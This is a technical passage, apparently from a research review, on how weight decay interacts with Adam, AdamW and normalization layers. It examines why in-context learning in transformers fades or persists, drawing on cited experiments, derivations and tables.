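Gronich and Vardi leave out ε, the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. They expect Adam to behave like gradient descent once ε dominates, which eventually happens. But in their three-layer networks trained on 1,024 MNIST images, the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ made little difference for most of training. An experimenter who uses Adam with λ = 0 therefore can't assume that the remaining push is toward the solution with the smaller weight norm, because it may be toward the other one.

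### Normalization layers and the effective learning rate

Removing decay can also slow a switch that weight norm doesn't cause. This happens when weights feed into a normalization layer, which rescales its inputs to a standard size. Multiplying those weights by a positive constant c leaves the layer's output unchanged, so L(cw) = L(w), where L is the loss. Differentiating gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so weights that are ten times larger have gradients ten times smaller.

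Now write w as ‖w‖u, where u is the direction of the weights and has length one. A plain gradient step without decay is

$$\|w\|\,u \;\leftarrow\; \|w\|\,u - \frac{\eta}{\|w\|}\,\nabla L(u)$$

Dividing by the old norm gives

$$u \;\leftarrow\; u - \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,\nabla L(u)$$

Only the direction of the weight vector w affects the network's output, so the **effective learning rate** is η/‖w‖². *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) derives this formula and shows that the effective rate for Adam is η/‖w‖. Adam's rate falls more slowly as the weights grow because Adam already compensates for smaller gradients.

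Without decay, the weights do grow. Rescaling them doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along w and every step is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared norm increases by η²‖∇L(w)‖² at each step. If ∇L(u) keeps roughly the same size, adding up these increases gives a simple result: after t steps, each step changes the weights by about 1/√(2t) of their length. With decay, growth and shrinkage eventually balance, and *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) puts the relative change at √(2ηλ) per step. (van Laarhoven's paper prints the balanced rate as √(η/λ), but his own formulas give √(ηλ), which agrees up to a constant.)

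With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, for example, each step changes the weights by 1% of their length once that length stabilizes. Without decay, the change per step is 1% at step 5,000, 0.1% by step 500,000 and 0.01% by step 50 million. A transient solution that persists in a run without decay may therefore be changing very slowly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, measured how weight decay affects the effective learning rate in an image classifier with normalization layers. The first layer's effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without decay, but stayed roughly constant between scheduled learning rate cuts with it. Decay also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small color images, from 73.6% to 77.7% for this type of network.

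To find out why, they trained without decay but rescaled each normalized layer after every epoch to match its norm in the run with decay. This rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the network's predictions, yet it recovered almost all of the gain from decay. Adding decay to the final layer, which had no normalization, recovered the rest. This is strong evidence that most of decay's benefit there came from faster learning.

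The same rescaling would be a useful control for a removal test, and holding the norm fixed addresses the same problem. At a minimum, the experimenter should report η/‖w‖² for each normalized layer (or η/‖w‖ under Adam). If this ratio falls far below its value in the run with decay, the solution's persistence is weak evidence for norm pressure.

### Noise, stability and plasticity

Decay also affects networks without normalization layers. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues studied image classifiers that see the same data many times. Without decay, the weights can grow until the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, and the random noise in the gradients shrinks as well. With decay and a large learning rate, the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. The group conjectures that this noise steers training toward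 networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights.

Their experiments fit this view better than the view that small weights help by themselves. Runs with the same λ but different initial learning rates ended with the same norm and training loss, yet their test errors differed. If noise moves a network out of a transient solution, removing decay could make that solution persist even when the solution that would replace it doesn't have a smaller norm. Training on the full dataset at every step avoids this problem.

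D'Angelo and colleagues found no regularizing effect from weight decay in language models, which typically see most of their data only once. Decay acted like a change in the effective learning rate and led to a lower training loss. It also kept training stable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training but rounds heavily. Setting λ to zero in a large model can therefore cause problems that don't arise in a small network trained at higher precision.

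Weight decay may also affect plasticity, which is how well a trained model learns from further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters at different decay strengths, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. Models pretrained with λ above the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, although very strong decay hurt pretraining. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, λ = 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but λ = 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

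If weak decay makes models less adaptable, a network trained without it might keep a transient solution for that reason. Han and colleagues' result makes this loss of plasticity a possible explanation for persistence, but it needs a direct test because they measured adaptation to new data, whereas a transient solution gives way during continued training on the same kind of data.

### The same λ under Adam and AdamW

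Comparing removal tests also requires knowing what λ does in each optimizer. Adam divides each weight's gradient by √v, its typical recent size. An L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient before this division, while AdamW shrinks the weight separately. Leaving out momentum and ε, the shrinkage per step is

$$\text{Adam with an L2 penalty: } \frac{\eta\lambda w}{\sqrt v} \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW: } \eta\lambda w$$

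With η = 10⁻³ and λ = 10⁻², AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.001% per step. Adam with the L2 penalty shrinks a weight by about 0.01% per step if its gradients are typically 0.1, and by about 1% if they are typically 0.001, provided that the penalty adds little to v. The penalty therefore shrinks weights with small gradients by the largest fraction, and those weights could belong mostly to one of the two solutions.

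Late in training, Adam with an L2 penalty can shrink weights at a rate that barely depends on the penalty strength λ. Once a network has fitted its data, the loss gradient may be much smaller than λw. Then √v is about the size of λw, so λ cancels when Adam divides by √v, and the weight shrinks by about η per step. Cutting λ tenfold may therefore change nothing, while setting it to zero stops the shrinkage. An experimenter who varies λ could find no effect on the timing of a switch that the penalty causes.

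AdamW avoids this, but it doesn't exactly penalize the ordinary weight norm. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that if Adam's scaling stayed fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to a penalty that penalizes weights with large typical gradients more heavily. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li that links AdamW's final solutions to a limit on the largest weight. So a successor with the smaller weight norm may have no advantage under AdamW if its largest weights are bigger.

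*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that an L2 penalty and weight decay differ under gradient descent with momentum, as well as under Adam. The λ values from runs with an L2 penalty and runs with AdamW are not on the same scale, so a reader can infer little about one from a "moderate" value in the other.

### How long a run has to be

AdamW does make the timescale of decay easy to calculate, because every weight shrinks by the same factor 1 − ηλ at each step. A weight with no opposing gradient has lost half its size after n steps, where

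$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n = \tfrac12, \qquad n \approx \frac{0.693}{\eta\lambda}$$

The natural unit of time is therefore 1/(ηλ), and the half-life is about 69% of it.

| η | λ | Half-life in steps | Weight left after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 693 | practically none |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 6,930 | 0.005% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 69,300 | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 6.9 million | 99% |

In the last row, λ isn't zero, but over 100,000 steps the run is almost the same as one without decay. If the learning rate changes during training, the experimenter should add up ηλ over all the steps. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original convention, where each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, a λ of 0.01 gives a half-life of 69 steps.

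Removing a transient solution usually takes more than one half-life. In Truong and colleagues' experiment on addition modulo 97, the norm fell by a factor of about 3.6 between memorization and grokking. Decay alone would take 1.85 half-lives to shrink the norm that much, or about 1,300 steps in the first row of the table and 12.8 million in the last. It takes longer when gradients rebuild the weights. With weak decay, we can therefore conclude little from a solution's persistence unless the run has lasted several times 1/(ηλ).

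At λ = 0, this timescale is infinite, so the length of the run has to be chosen another way. In networks with normalization layers, the run should last at least long enough to give the weights as much opportunity to change direction as they had with decay. Suppose the switch takes 200,000 steps in the earlier example, where decay keeps the relative change at 1% per step. The relative changes then add up to 2,000. Without decay, they add up to about √(2T) after T steps, so the run needs two million steps to match. This is a rough minimum, since it assumes plain gradient descent and gradients of similar size in both runs.

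The amount of training data also affects the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a linear model trained with squared error and no weight decay. With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, their formula gives a delay of about 700 steps for 2,000 training examples, but about 56,000 steps for 1,111. The delay occurs because the error on new data falls more slowly than the training error and crosses the accuracy threshold later, not because the model switches between solutions. Yet a 10,000-step run on the smaller dataset would look like lasting memorization.

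With fewer than 1,000 examples, the same model never generalizes perfectly, because some directions in its weights don't affect the training loss and gradient descent leaves them at their initial values. Persistence at λ = 0 is permanent in this case, and this can be proved. Under cross-entropy, the margin bias may still be acting, and its effect can take longer than any feasible run to appear, as it does in Lyu and colleagues' modular-addition network. An experimenter can then report only how many steps the transient solution lasted and at what effective learning rate, and compare that with the delay extrapolated from runs at small positive λ.

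## In-context learning with and without weight decay on the whole network

Transformers trained without weight decay still lose in-context learning (ICL), both when they label images and when they solve regression problems, so decay isn't necessary for ICL to disappear. Slow learning and short runs would make this removal test hard to interpret only if ICL had persisted at λ = 0. The effect of adding decay is less certain.

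### The 2023 penalty experiment

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 characters, with 20 drawings of each. They used Adam for up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences, with two random seeds per setting. Chan's 2022 runs had stopped after 500,000 steps. In a full run, the network receives about 1.6 billion sequences, almost all of them new. But there are only 32,000 drawings, so each one is the query about 50,000 times, and the network has plenty of opportunity to memorize its label.

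To see whether regularization could stop in-context learning (ICL) from fading, the group tried several strengths of L2 penalty on the whole network except the batch normalization parameters. As the penalty increased, ICL accuracy declined more slowly, until its curve was flat. In some of these runs, in-weights learning (IWL) faded instead: its accuracy rose slightly and then fell.

Above a strength of 10⁻⁴, this pattern no longer held. ICL faded again, and IWL accuracy never rose above zero. Singh's group describes these networks as over-regularized, which makes sense because a strong enough penalty can make the total loss lower with smaller weights, even if the network loses some accuracy. But the hybrid strategy that the group identified in 2025 may still have replaced ICL. That strategy can use its memorized pairings only when the correct label is in the context, and the IWL test leaves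 that label out, so a network using the hybrid strategy would also fail the test.

### Does ICL have the smaller norm?

Singh and colleagues infer that ICL is the lower-norm solution, which assumes that training always ends at the solution with the lower total of loss and weight-decay penalty. They didn't measure the norms, and the penalty could favor ICL for other reasons.

One such reason is Adam, which divides the penalty's pull on each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient. With 1,600 characters and 32 sequences per step, a given character is the query about once every 50 steps. Suppose some weights store only that character's label and receive a gradient only on those steps. Their typical gradient is about a seventh (1/√50) of what it would be with equally large gradients at every step. As long as loss gradients dominate Adam's average, the penalty shrinks these weights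 about seven times as fast as equally large weights that ICL uses at every step. Real networks share weights between characters, so the true difference is probably smaller, but ICL could still survive the penalty even if both solutions had the same norm.

It's also unclear which solution the penalty was suppressing. IWL accuracy rose only slowly in the unpenalized runs, and much of what replaced ICL may have been the hybrid strategy. In that case, ICL's weight norm should be compared with the hybrid's rather than with that of a purely memorizing network.

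These runs also don't show that ICL would last forever, and Singh's group limits the claim to the timescales it tested. The learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ at step 4,000 and then fell with the inverse square root of the step number, ending at about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. On this schedule, a run would have to continue to about 200 million steps to double the sum of its learning rates. Some other changes that seemed to preserve ICL only delayed its decline. For example, ICL declined more gradually with 12,800 characters than with 1,600, but it still declined. The penalty may also only delay the decline, on a longer timescale.

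The results still count against the idea that weight decay drives ICL out. If an implicit pressure of strength μ were already pushing the network toward a successor with a smaller norm, then adding weight decay of strength λ should shorten the delay, according to the formula T = c/(λ + μ). Instead, it made ICL last longer. This argument relies only on the direction of the effect, so it holds whether or not ICL has the smaller norm.

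The group could have measured the norms in networks it already had. In a separate experiment on transformer width, it trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could solve. Comparing the norms of these two sets of networks at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition, would test the claim much more directly.

### Fading in a two-layer network

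In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the fading of ICL in a two-layer network small enough to analyze part by part. It had nothing between its attention layers, and each sequence contained only two labeled pictures and a query. They trained it on 12,800 characters using Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and the training settings they list include no weight decay. A fixed, pretrained network converted the pictures into vectors. The 2023 runs had also trained this part, so the 2025 result shows that ICL can fade without any change in how the network encodes pictures.

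ICL dominated early in training. The gradual shift to the hybrid strategy happened between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, or roughly 94,000 to 625,000 steps. By the end, when the context contained the correct label but not the query's character, the network chose the correct label over the other context label 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network's accuracy across all 12,800 labels was 0.08%, which is above the chance level of 0.008% but still negligible.

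The group also traced the switch to a change in what the layer-1 attention heads attend to. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which draws information from particular earlier items. In ICL, layer-1 heads copy information about each picture to the label that follows it, and layer-2 heads then find the label whose picture matches the query. In the hybrid strategy, the layer-1 heads attend to the label itself, so layer 2 finds the label that the network has memorized for the query's character.

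Layer 2 does almost the same job in both strategies. When the researchers took layer 2 from the end of training and inserted it into earlier versions of the network, in-context learning still rose and fell as before, apart from a flat stretch at the very start. When they froze the first half of the network partway through training, the network's behavior stopped changing.

This overlap complicates any comparison of norms. In the circuit-efficiency theory, each circuit has its own weights, so a network can reduce its weight norm by dropping one. Here the two strategies share layer 2, so any reduction has to come mainly from the first half of the network. Someone measuring only the whole-network norm could easily miss that reduction among the other changes over a long training run.

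The hybrid strategy also doesn't need ICL to come first. When the group prevented layer-1 heads from attending to the previous item, ICL never appeared, but the hybrid developed on much the same schedule. So the hybrid seems to be a slower competitor that forms independently of ICL.

### Why identical pictures make ICL last

If weight decay doesn't cause ICL to fade, a small disadvantage in loss might, as Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023. ICL requires the network to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, and attention never matches perfectly, whereas a memorized label is the same in every sequence.

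Imperfect matching can raise the loss even when every answer is correct. In a simplified example, the context contains two labels, no other label competes, and each label's logit is s times its share of the attention. In a network that gives the correct label 80% of the attention, that label's logit leads by 0.6s. In one that gives it 90%, the lead is 0.8s. At s = 10, the cross-entropy losses are about 0.0025 and 0.0003, so training would still favor the network with the sharper match.

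To study how such a difference plays out over training, Singh and colleagues built a toy model. Apart from scaling constants, its loss is

$$(\ell_{\text{ICL}} + \delta)\,\ell_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\,\|a\|^2\,\|d\|^2$$

Here $\ell_{\text{ICL}}$ and $\ell_{\text{hybrid}}$ measure how far each strategy is from being complete. The vector a contains the weights that only ICL uses, d contains those that only the hybrid uses, and both strategies share the remaining weights. The last term penalizes keeping both strategies. It is zero when either a or d is zero, however large the other is, so it is not a form of weight decay.

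If δ is zero, completing either strategy brings the first term to zero. ICL is quicker to learn because a has fewer entries than d, so it appears first and persists. If δ is 0.1, a complete ICL strategy still leaves a loss of 0.1 times $\ell_{\text{hybrid}}$, which the network can remove only by learning the hybrid. ICL then appears first and fades later. A small difference in loss is therefore enough to produce a transient solution in this model, without any preference for small weights overall.

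The model also implies that ICL could last if its disadvantage were removed. The group removed it by making the relevant context picture an exact copy of the query, which made matching as easy as possible for ICL. Each character still had 20 different drawings, so memorizing the labels was no easier or harder than before.

In the two-layer network, ICL persisted to the end of training. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, but that comparison is weaker because ICL had only partly faded by the end of the ordinary 12-layer run. In both networks, a change in the data protected ICL without added weight decay.

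The 2023 results on dataset size are consistent with this. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings each. ICL peaked lower and faded faster with 160 drawings of each of 1,600 characters than with 20 drawings of each of 12,800 characters. More variation among the drawings of a character should make matching harder. However, each character also appears more often in the 1,600-character dataset, which should speed up memorization, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of matching.

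Weight norm may still contribute to the fading. In the example above, raising s from 10 to 13.3 would give the network with 80% attention the same lead of 8 as the other network, but that requires larger weights. These experiments rule out explicit decay as a cause, but the implicit pressure that Lyu and Li describe could still help the hybrid strategy take over.

The matched pictures suggest that the successor normally needs less norm per logit than ICL, but the 2023 penalty experiment suggests that it needs more. Both could be true at different levels of confidence, because memorized pairings may take a lot of norm to store but give a cleaner match once stored. ICL would then need less norm to reach a small logit lead and more to reach a large one. A penalty keeps leads small, which would favor ICL. Without a penalty, leads keep growing, and the successor would eventually need less norm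 than ICL. Testing this would require measuring both norms at several leads, which neither study did.

### Regression with weight decay set to zero

Squared error avoids much of this ambiguity because the targets fix the size of the outputs. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used squared error and set weight decay to zero.

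In this setup, a task is a list of eight numbers, t. The network receives up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is the weighted sum t·x plus noise with variance 0.125. It must predict each y from the corresponding x and the earlier pairs. During training, t always comes from a fixed set of M tasks, so the network can do well in two ways.

One is ridge regression, which estimates t from the context alone:

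$$\hat t = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here X and Y contain the earlier pairs, and σ² is the noise variance. This works for any task, including new ones. (Ridge regression has an L2 penalty of its own, but the penalty applies to the estimate of t and has nothing to do with decay on the network's weights.)

The other way is to memorize the M training tasks and use the context to work out which one is in play. The best estimate is then an average of the memorized tasks, in which task m has weight

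$$p_m \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - t_m^\top x_j\right)^2\right)$$

The specialized method gives almost no weight to tasks that fit the earlier pairs badly. With 16 possible tasks, two or three pairs are usually enough to identify the right one, whereas ridge regression needs many more to estimate its eight unknown numbers. The specialized method therefore has lower expected loss on the training tasks for any finite M, although its advantage shrinks as M grows. It does worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

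Carroll's group used Adam to train a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. They repeated this from the same initial weights for values of M from 1 to 32,768 and for an unlimited supply of tasks. To see which method a network was using, they measured its loss on new tasks. This loss falls as the network approaches ridge regression and rises again as it specializes.

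When the number of tasks M was between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell toward the ridge level and then rose, so ridge regression was a transient solution. With very few tasks, the networks specialized without first approaching ridge regression. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

| Number of training tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Method at the end of training |
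|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | specialized |
| 32 | 3,180 | specialized |
| 64 | 9,200 | specialized |
| 128 | 14,700 | specialized |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge regression |

The learning rate was still rising during the first 50,000 steps, so the exact times partly depend on the learning rate schedule. The paper lists only one training seed, but three smaller versions of the network behaved similarly.

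This is the clearest case of a switch without weight decay, because λ is explicitly zero and the successor is known to have the lower loss. But a successor with lower loss should replace the earlier solution at λ = 0 whatever the norms are, so we can't tell from the switch which solution has the smaller norm. Finding out would require measuring the norms or repeating the runs with decay. Carroll and colleagues explain the early preference for ridge regression by a changing tradeoff between loss and complexity. Their explanation is an alternative to norm pressure and doesn't measure complexity by weight norm.

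In the runs with 362 or more tasks, the networks kept using ridge regression even though specializing would have lowered the expected loss and there was no weight decay to prevent it. Carroll's group considers several explanations, including too little training, limited capacity and a loss of plasticity, without settling on one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* supports slow learning as at least part of the explanation. It finds that the time before a network specializes grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and that memorization keeps increasing beyond the supposed threshold.

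### Weight decay and unseen tokens

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) examined a more demanding form of ICL and found that stronger weight decay made little or no difference. A penalty that preserves ICL in the picture task therefore might not do so in other tasks.

Language models represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of learned numbers called an embedding. Anand's group asks whether a network can still use the context when a token's embedding is random and so carries no learned information. Similarly, a reader who has never seen the word "gluck" can tell that it is a noun in "the gluck is wug". The group calls this ability structural in-context learning (ICL), and calls the ordinary kind, in which the tokens are familiar, conditional ICL.

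A six-layer transformer was trained on short artificial sentences such as "dog is happy" and "is happy dog". It had to work out whether a query word was a noun or an adjective, then output the words in a pattern that depended on the answer. It could infer the part of speech from the sentence or memorize it for each of the 10,000 words. Accuracy on random embeddings peaked early and then collapsed, although most networks kept some conditional in-context learning.

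The group then raised weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 in a setting where a few words were very common and most were rare. The network still failed on unseen tokens. They conclude that regularization preserves conditional ICL but not structural ICL. The claim about structural ICL comes from their own experiment, while the claim about conditional ICL relies on the 2023 picture-task results.

The change in decay was also a weak intervention. Anand and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and their networks reached near-perfect validation accuracy within 60,000 steps. If the learning rate is constant, decay of 0.01 shrinks a weight with no opposing gradient by only about 3% over that time, and decay of 0.1 shrinks it by about 26%. The L2 penalty in the picture task went through Adam's rescaling, which can make it act much faster. So the lack of an effect here doesn't show that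 a penalty as strong as the one in the picture task would also have no effect. The comparison also includes no run with zero decay.

Resetting the embeddings had a much larger effect. When the group replaced all of them with new random values every 1,000 steps, the network kept near-perfect structural ICL. If the resets stopped partway through training, the network could still keep this ability while memorizing common words afterward. In ordinary training, structural ICL disappeared at about the time a simple classifier could first read a word's part of speech from its embedding. This suggests that the network loses the ability because it comes to rely on information that random embeddings lack. A reset also returns the embeddings to their original size, so a cleaner test would restore their size without erasing what they encode.

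Conditional ICL also depended on the training data. Some words in the artificial language could be either nouns or adjectives, and memorization can't determine which. When 1% of words were ambiguous, the network mostly memorized the unambiguous ones, but when 50% were, it used the context even for words it could have memorized. As with the identical pictures, making one strategy more useful for the training data changed which one lasted.

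The evidence that whole-network decay opposes the fading of ICL therefore comes mainly from one penalty experiment with two seeds per setting. The evidence that fading doesn't require decay is much stronger, because it comes from different tasks, losses and network sizes, and any slowing of learning at λ = 0 would have made the fading harder to see. Nguyen and Reddy's opposite result is compatible with both findings, because they penalized the attention weights more heavily.

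## Weight decay on some layers only

Weight decay can protect in-context learning (ICL) or help remove it, depending on which layers it acts on. The evidence comes from experiments that applied stronger weight decay to some parts of a network than to others.

### One kind of layer at a time

The 12-layer network from the picture task has three main parts. A ResNet, a standard image-processing network, turns each picture into a vector. Self-attention layers then move information between positions in the sequence. Each attention layer is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

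In 2023, Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to one part of the model at a time. ICL still faded with decay on the self-attention layers alone, but it faded less with decay on the MLP layers or the ResNet. The group's explanation relies on earlier work that found memorized information in MLP layers. If the MLP layers store the memorized labels, decay there weakens them, and ICL has less competition.

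Their experiments with wider networks also suggest that ICL competes with in-weights learning (IWL). Wider networks reached a higher peak of ICL and lost it more slowly. Extra width consistently helped on data that only IWL could solve, but did not consistently help on data that only ICL could solve. So the wider networks probably kept ICL longer because the two strategies interfered less, not because the networks were better at ICL.

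ICL fades even without weight decay, so the runs with decay only on attention don't show whether that decay sped up the fading or did nothing. Testing this would require comparing how quickly ICL declined in those runs and in the runs without decay. With two seeds per setting, only a large difference would be convincing.

The ResNet result is hard to attribute to norm pressure because the ResNet contains batch normalization, and decay on the weights that feed into batch normalization mainly raises their effective learning rate. A faster-changing ResNet might hurt memorized labels more than ICL, because a memorized label is useful only if the later layers still recognize the character's vector, while ICL compares pictures that the same ResNet has just processed. This is speculative, but it would fit the finding by Anand's group that regularly replacing a network's embeddings preserved a form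 of ICL.

### Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network

Nguyen and Reddy used a simpler task that can also be solved by either ICL or IWL. They created K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a fixed random label of +1 or −1. Each sequence contains 100 labeled items, followed by an unlabeled copy of one of them.

Their network has a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. They trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent, which avoids the complications of Adam. With the default decay strength of 10⁻¹⁰ and a learning rate of 0.01, decay alone would take about 700 billion steps to halve a weight, so the default run effectively has no weight decay.

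With far fewer than 10,000 items, the network memorized the labels and never acquired ICL, but with far more it acquired ICL abruptly. ICL later faded if training continued for much longer and the attention weights were penalized more heavily than the MLP weights.

### A model in which the logits add

To explain the fading, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the network with a simpler model. They assume that attention does all of the ICL and the MLP does all of the memorizing, that each produces its own logit, and that the network adds the two. They also reduce the attention layer to two numbers, β and w:

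$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w\sum_{j} a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta x_j\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_k\cdot x}}$$

Here x is the unlabeled item, $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context, and $a_j$ is the share of attention that item j receives. A large β concentrates attention on the matching item, and w sets how strongly its label affects the answer.

After ICL has formed, β is large and nearly all the attention goes to the match. Attention then adds w to the correct label's logit. Write φ for the amount that the MLP adds. The cross-entropy loss on that item is

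$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(\varphi + w)}\right) \approx e^{-\varphi}\,e^{-w}$$

The approximation holds when φ + w is large. Averaging over all the items gives $c_3 e^{-w}$, where $c_3$ is the average of $e^{-\varphi}$. This quantity is about 1 when the MLP has memorized nothing, and it falls toward zero as the MLP memorizes the labels. With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda_w$ on w alone, the loss becomes

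$$c_3\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda_w}{2}\,w^2$$

The first term pushes w up and the penalty pulls it down. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the point where they balance:

$$c_3\,e^{-w} = \lambda_w w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda_w}$$

The Lambert W function solves equations of this form. W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. For example, 1 × e¹ is about 2.718, so W(2.718) is about 1. The solution here is

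$$w = W\!\left(\frac{c_3}{\lambda_w}\right)$$

W increases with its argument, so w falls as the MLP memorizes. The table shows this for $\lambda_w = 10^{-3}$. The last two columns assume that the MLP gives every item the same logit, so φ = −ln c₃.

| c₃ | c₃/λ_w | Attention's logit, w | MLP's logit, φ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.39 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.75 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
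| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9.2 | 9.3 |

The total keeps rising while attention's part shrinks, so the network gets better at the training task as it loses ICL. Memorization weakens the gradient that had been counteracting the penalty on w, but it wouldn't reduce w without the penalty. As a rule of thumb, ICL fades once $c_3$ has fallen to about $\lambda_w$. In separate tests, the MLP reduced $c_3$ to below 10⁻⁵, so even a weak penalty on attention could eventually remove ICL.

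If $\lambda_w$ is zero, gradient descent changes w at a rate of $c_3 e^{-w}$, which is always positive. So w rises more and more slowly but never falls, no matter how well the MLP memorizes. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that some penalty on attention, however small, is necessary for ICL to fade in this model.

ICL test accuracy could still fall while w rises. The MLP has no stored label for an unfamiliar item and may output a large logit for the wrong label. If those logits outgrew w, accuracy would drop. This is less likely in the model, because ICL leaves the MLP little loss to reduce. At w = 5.25, the MLP's gradients are about 190 times smaller than they would be without attention's contribution.

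### How quickly ICL fades

A rough estimate of the delay needs one more assumption, that φ grows at a rate a times the remaining loss, where a is a constant. If memorization is slow enough for w to stay at its balance point, the remaining loss equals $\lambda_w w$, and φ grows at a rate of $a\lambda_w w$. The time for w to fall from $w_0$ to $w_1$ is then

$$T \approx \frac{1}{a\lambda_w}\left[\ln\frac{w_0}{w_1} + \frac{1}{w_1} - \frac{1}{w_0}\right]$$

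Starting from no memorization, w takes about 2,500/a to fall to 1 at $\lambda_w = 10^{-3}$ and about 28,000/a at $10^{-4}$. Reducing the decay strength tenfold therefore delays the fading slightly more than tenfold. As $\lambda_w$ approaches zero, the delay grows without bound. In the earlier formula T = c/(λ + μ), this corresponds to μ = 0.

Nguyen and Reddy trained the one-layer transformer with many values of $\lambda_w$, the strength of weight decay on attention. They recorded when ICL accuracy fell to 90% after first reaching at least 99%. Accuracy fell sooner with stronger decay. Some runs never reached 99%, and Nguyen and Reddy note that strong enough decay also interferes with the formation of ICL. Other runs acquired ICL but hadn't lost it by the end of training.

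They think ICL lasted in those runs because the delay before its loss was longer than training. Their model predicts this, but the runs give only a lower limit on the delay. The sweep is good evidence that decay on attention speeds up the loss of ICL in this network, but the claim that ICL would last forever at zero decay depends on the model. Extrapolating 1/T to zero decay from the runs that lost ICL would test that claim.

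They also tested the assumption that the two circuits work independently. Suppose ICL has formed and the MLP has memorized little. When the context contains a match, the loss is about $e^{-w}$. When it doesn't, attention still settles on whichever item looks most similar and copies its label, which is wrong half the time. A wrong label costs about w, so the average loss is about w/2. This gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac12 \ln \mathcal{L}_{\text{ICL}}$$

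At w = 5.25, for example, the loss is about 0.005 with a match and 2.6 without one. A similar argument gives the reverse relation after ICL has faded. The losses of the full one-layer transformer closely followed these relations in the runs where ICL faded. This agreement is informative because attention's output passes through the MLP in that network, so the architecture does not force the two logits to add.

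The model also predicted that the number of items the network needs before it acquires ICL grows as the context length to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. This supports the model's account of how ICL forms, but it has little bearing on whether ICL can fade without weight decay.

### One decay strength for several circuits

Nguyen and Reddy warn against applying this result directly to larger networks. A single global λ acts on several circuits at once, and its effects on each are hard to separate. They suggest this may explain the puzzling results of the picture task. They also point out that attention's output may pass through the MLP, in which case decay on the MLP could slow both memorizing and generalizing.

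Extending their model a little shows how a global λ can reverse the result. Let the MLP have its own decay strength, $\lambda_m$. Suppose that attention needs a squared norm of w² to add w to the correct logit, while the MLP needs Pφ² to add φ for every item. (This treats the MLP's output as proportional to its weights, which is a simplification.) For a fixed total logit, the penalty is lowest when

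$$\frac{w}{\varphi} = \frac{\lambda_m P}{\lambda_w}$$

Memorizing thousands of unrelated labels probably takes far more weight than copying one from the context, so P should be large. If P is 100 and both parts have the same decay strength, attention supplies 99% of the total. Nguyen and Reddy's simulations of the reduced model used decay strengths of 10⁻³ for attention and 10⁻¹⁰ for the MLP. With P still at 100, the ratio becomes 10⁻⁵ and the MLP supplies almost all of the total. The same two circuits can therefore favor ICL or memorization depending only on how the experimenter divides the decay between them.

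The table compares this extended model with the picture task.

| Where decay acts | Extended model | Picture task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | ICL fades | ICL faded |
| MLP only | ICL lasts | ICL faded less |
| Whole network, moderate strength | ICL lasts if P is above 1 | ICL lasted |
| Nowhere | ICL lasts | ICL faded |

The simple model predicts the correct direction whenever there is weight decay, but fails when there is none. Changing P can't fix this, because each circuit's weight norm doesn't matter without a penalty.

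### How ICL can fade without decay

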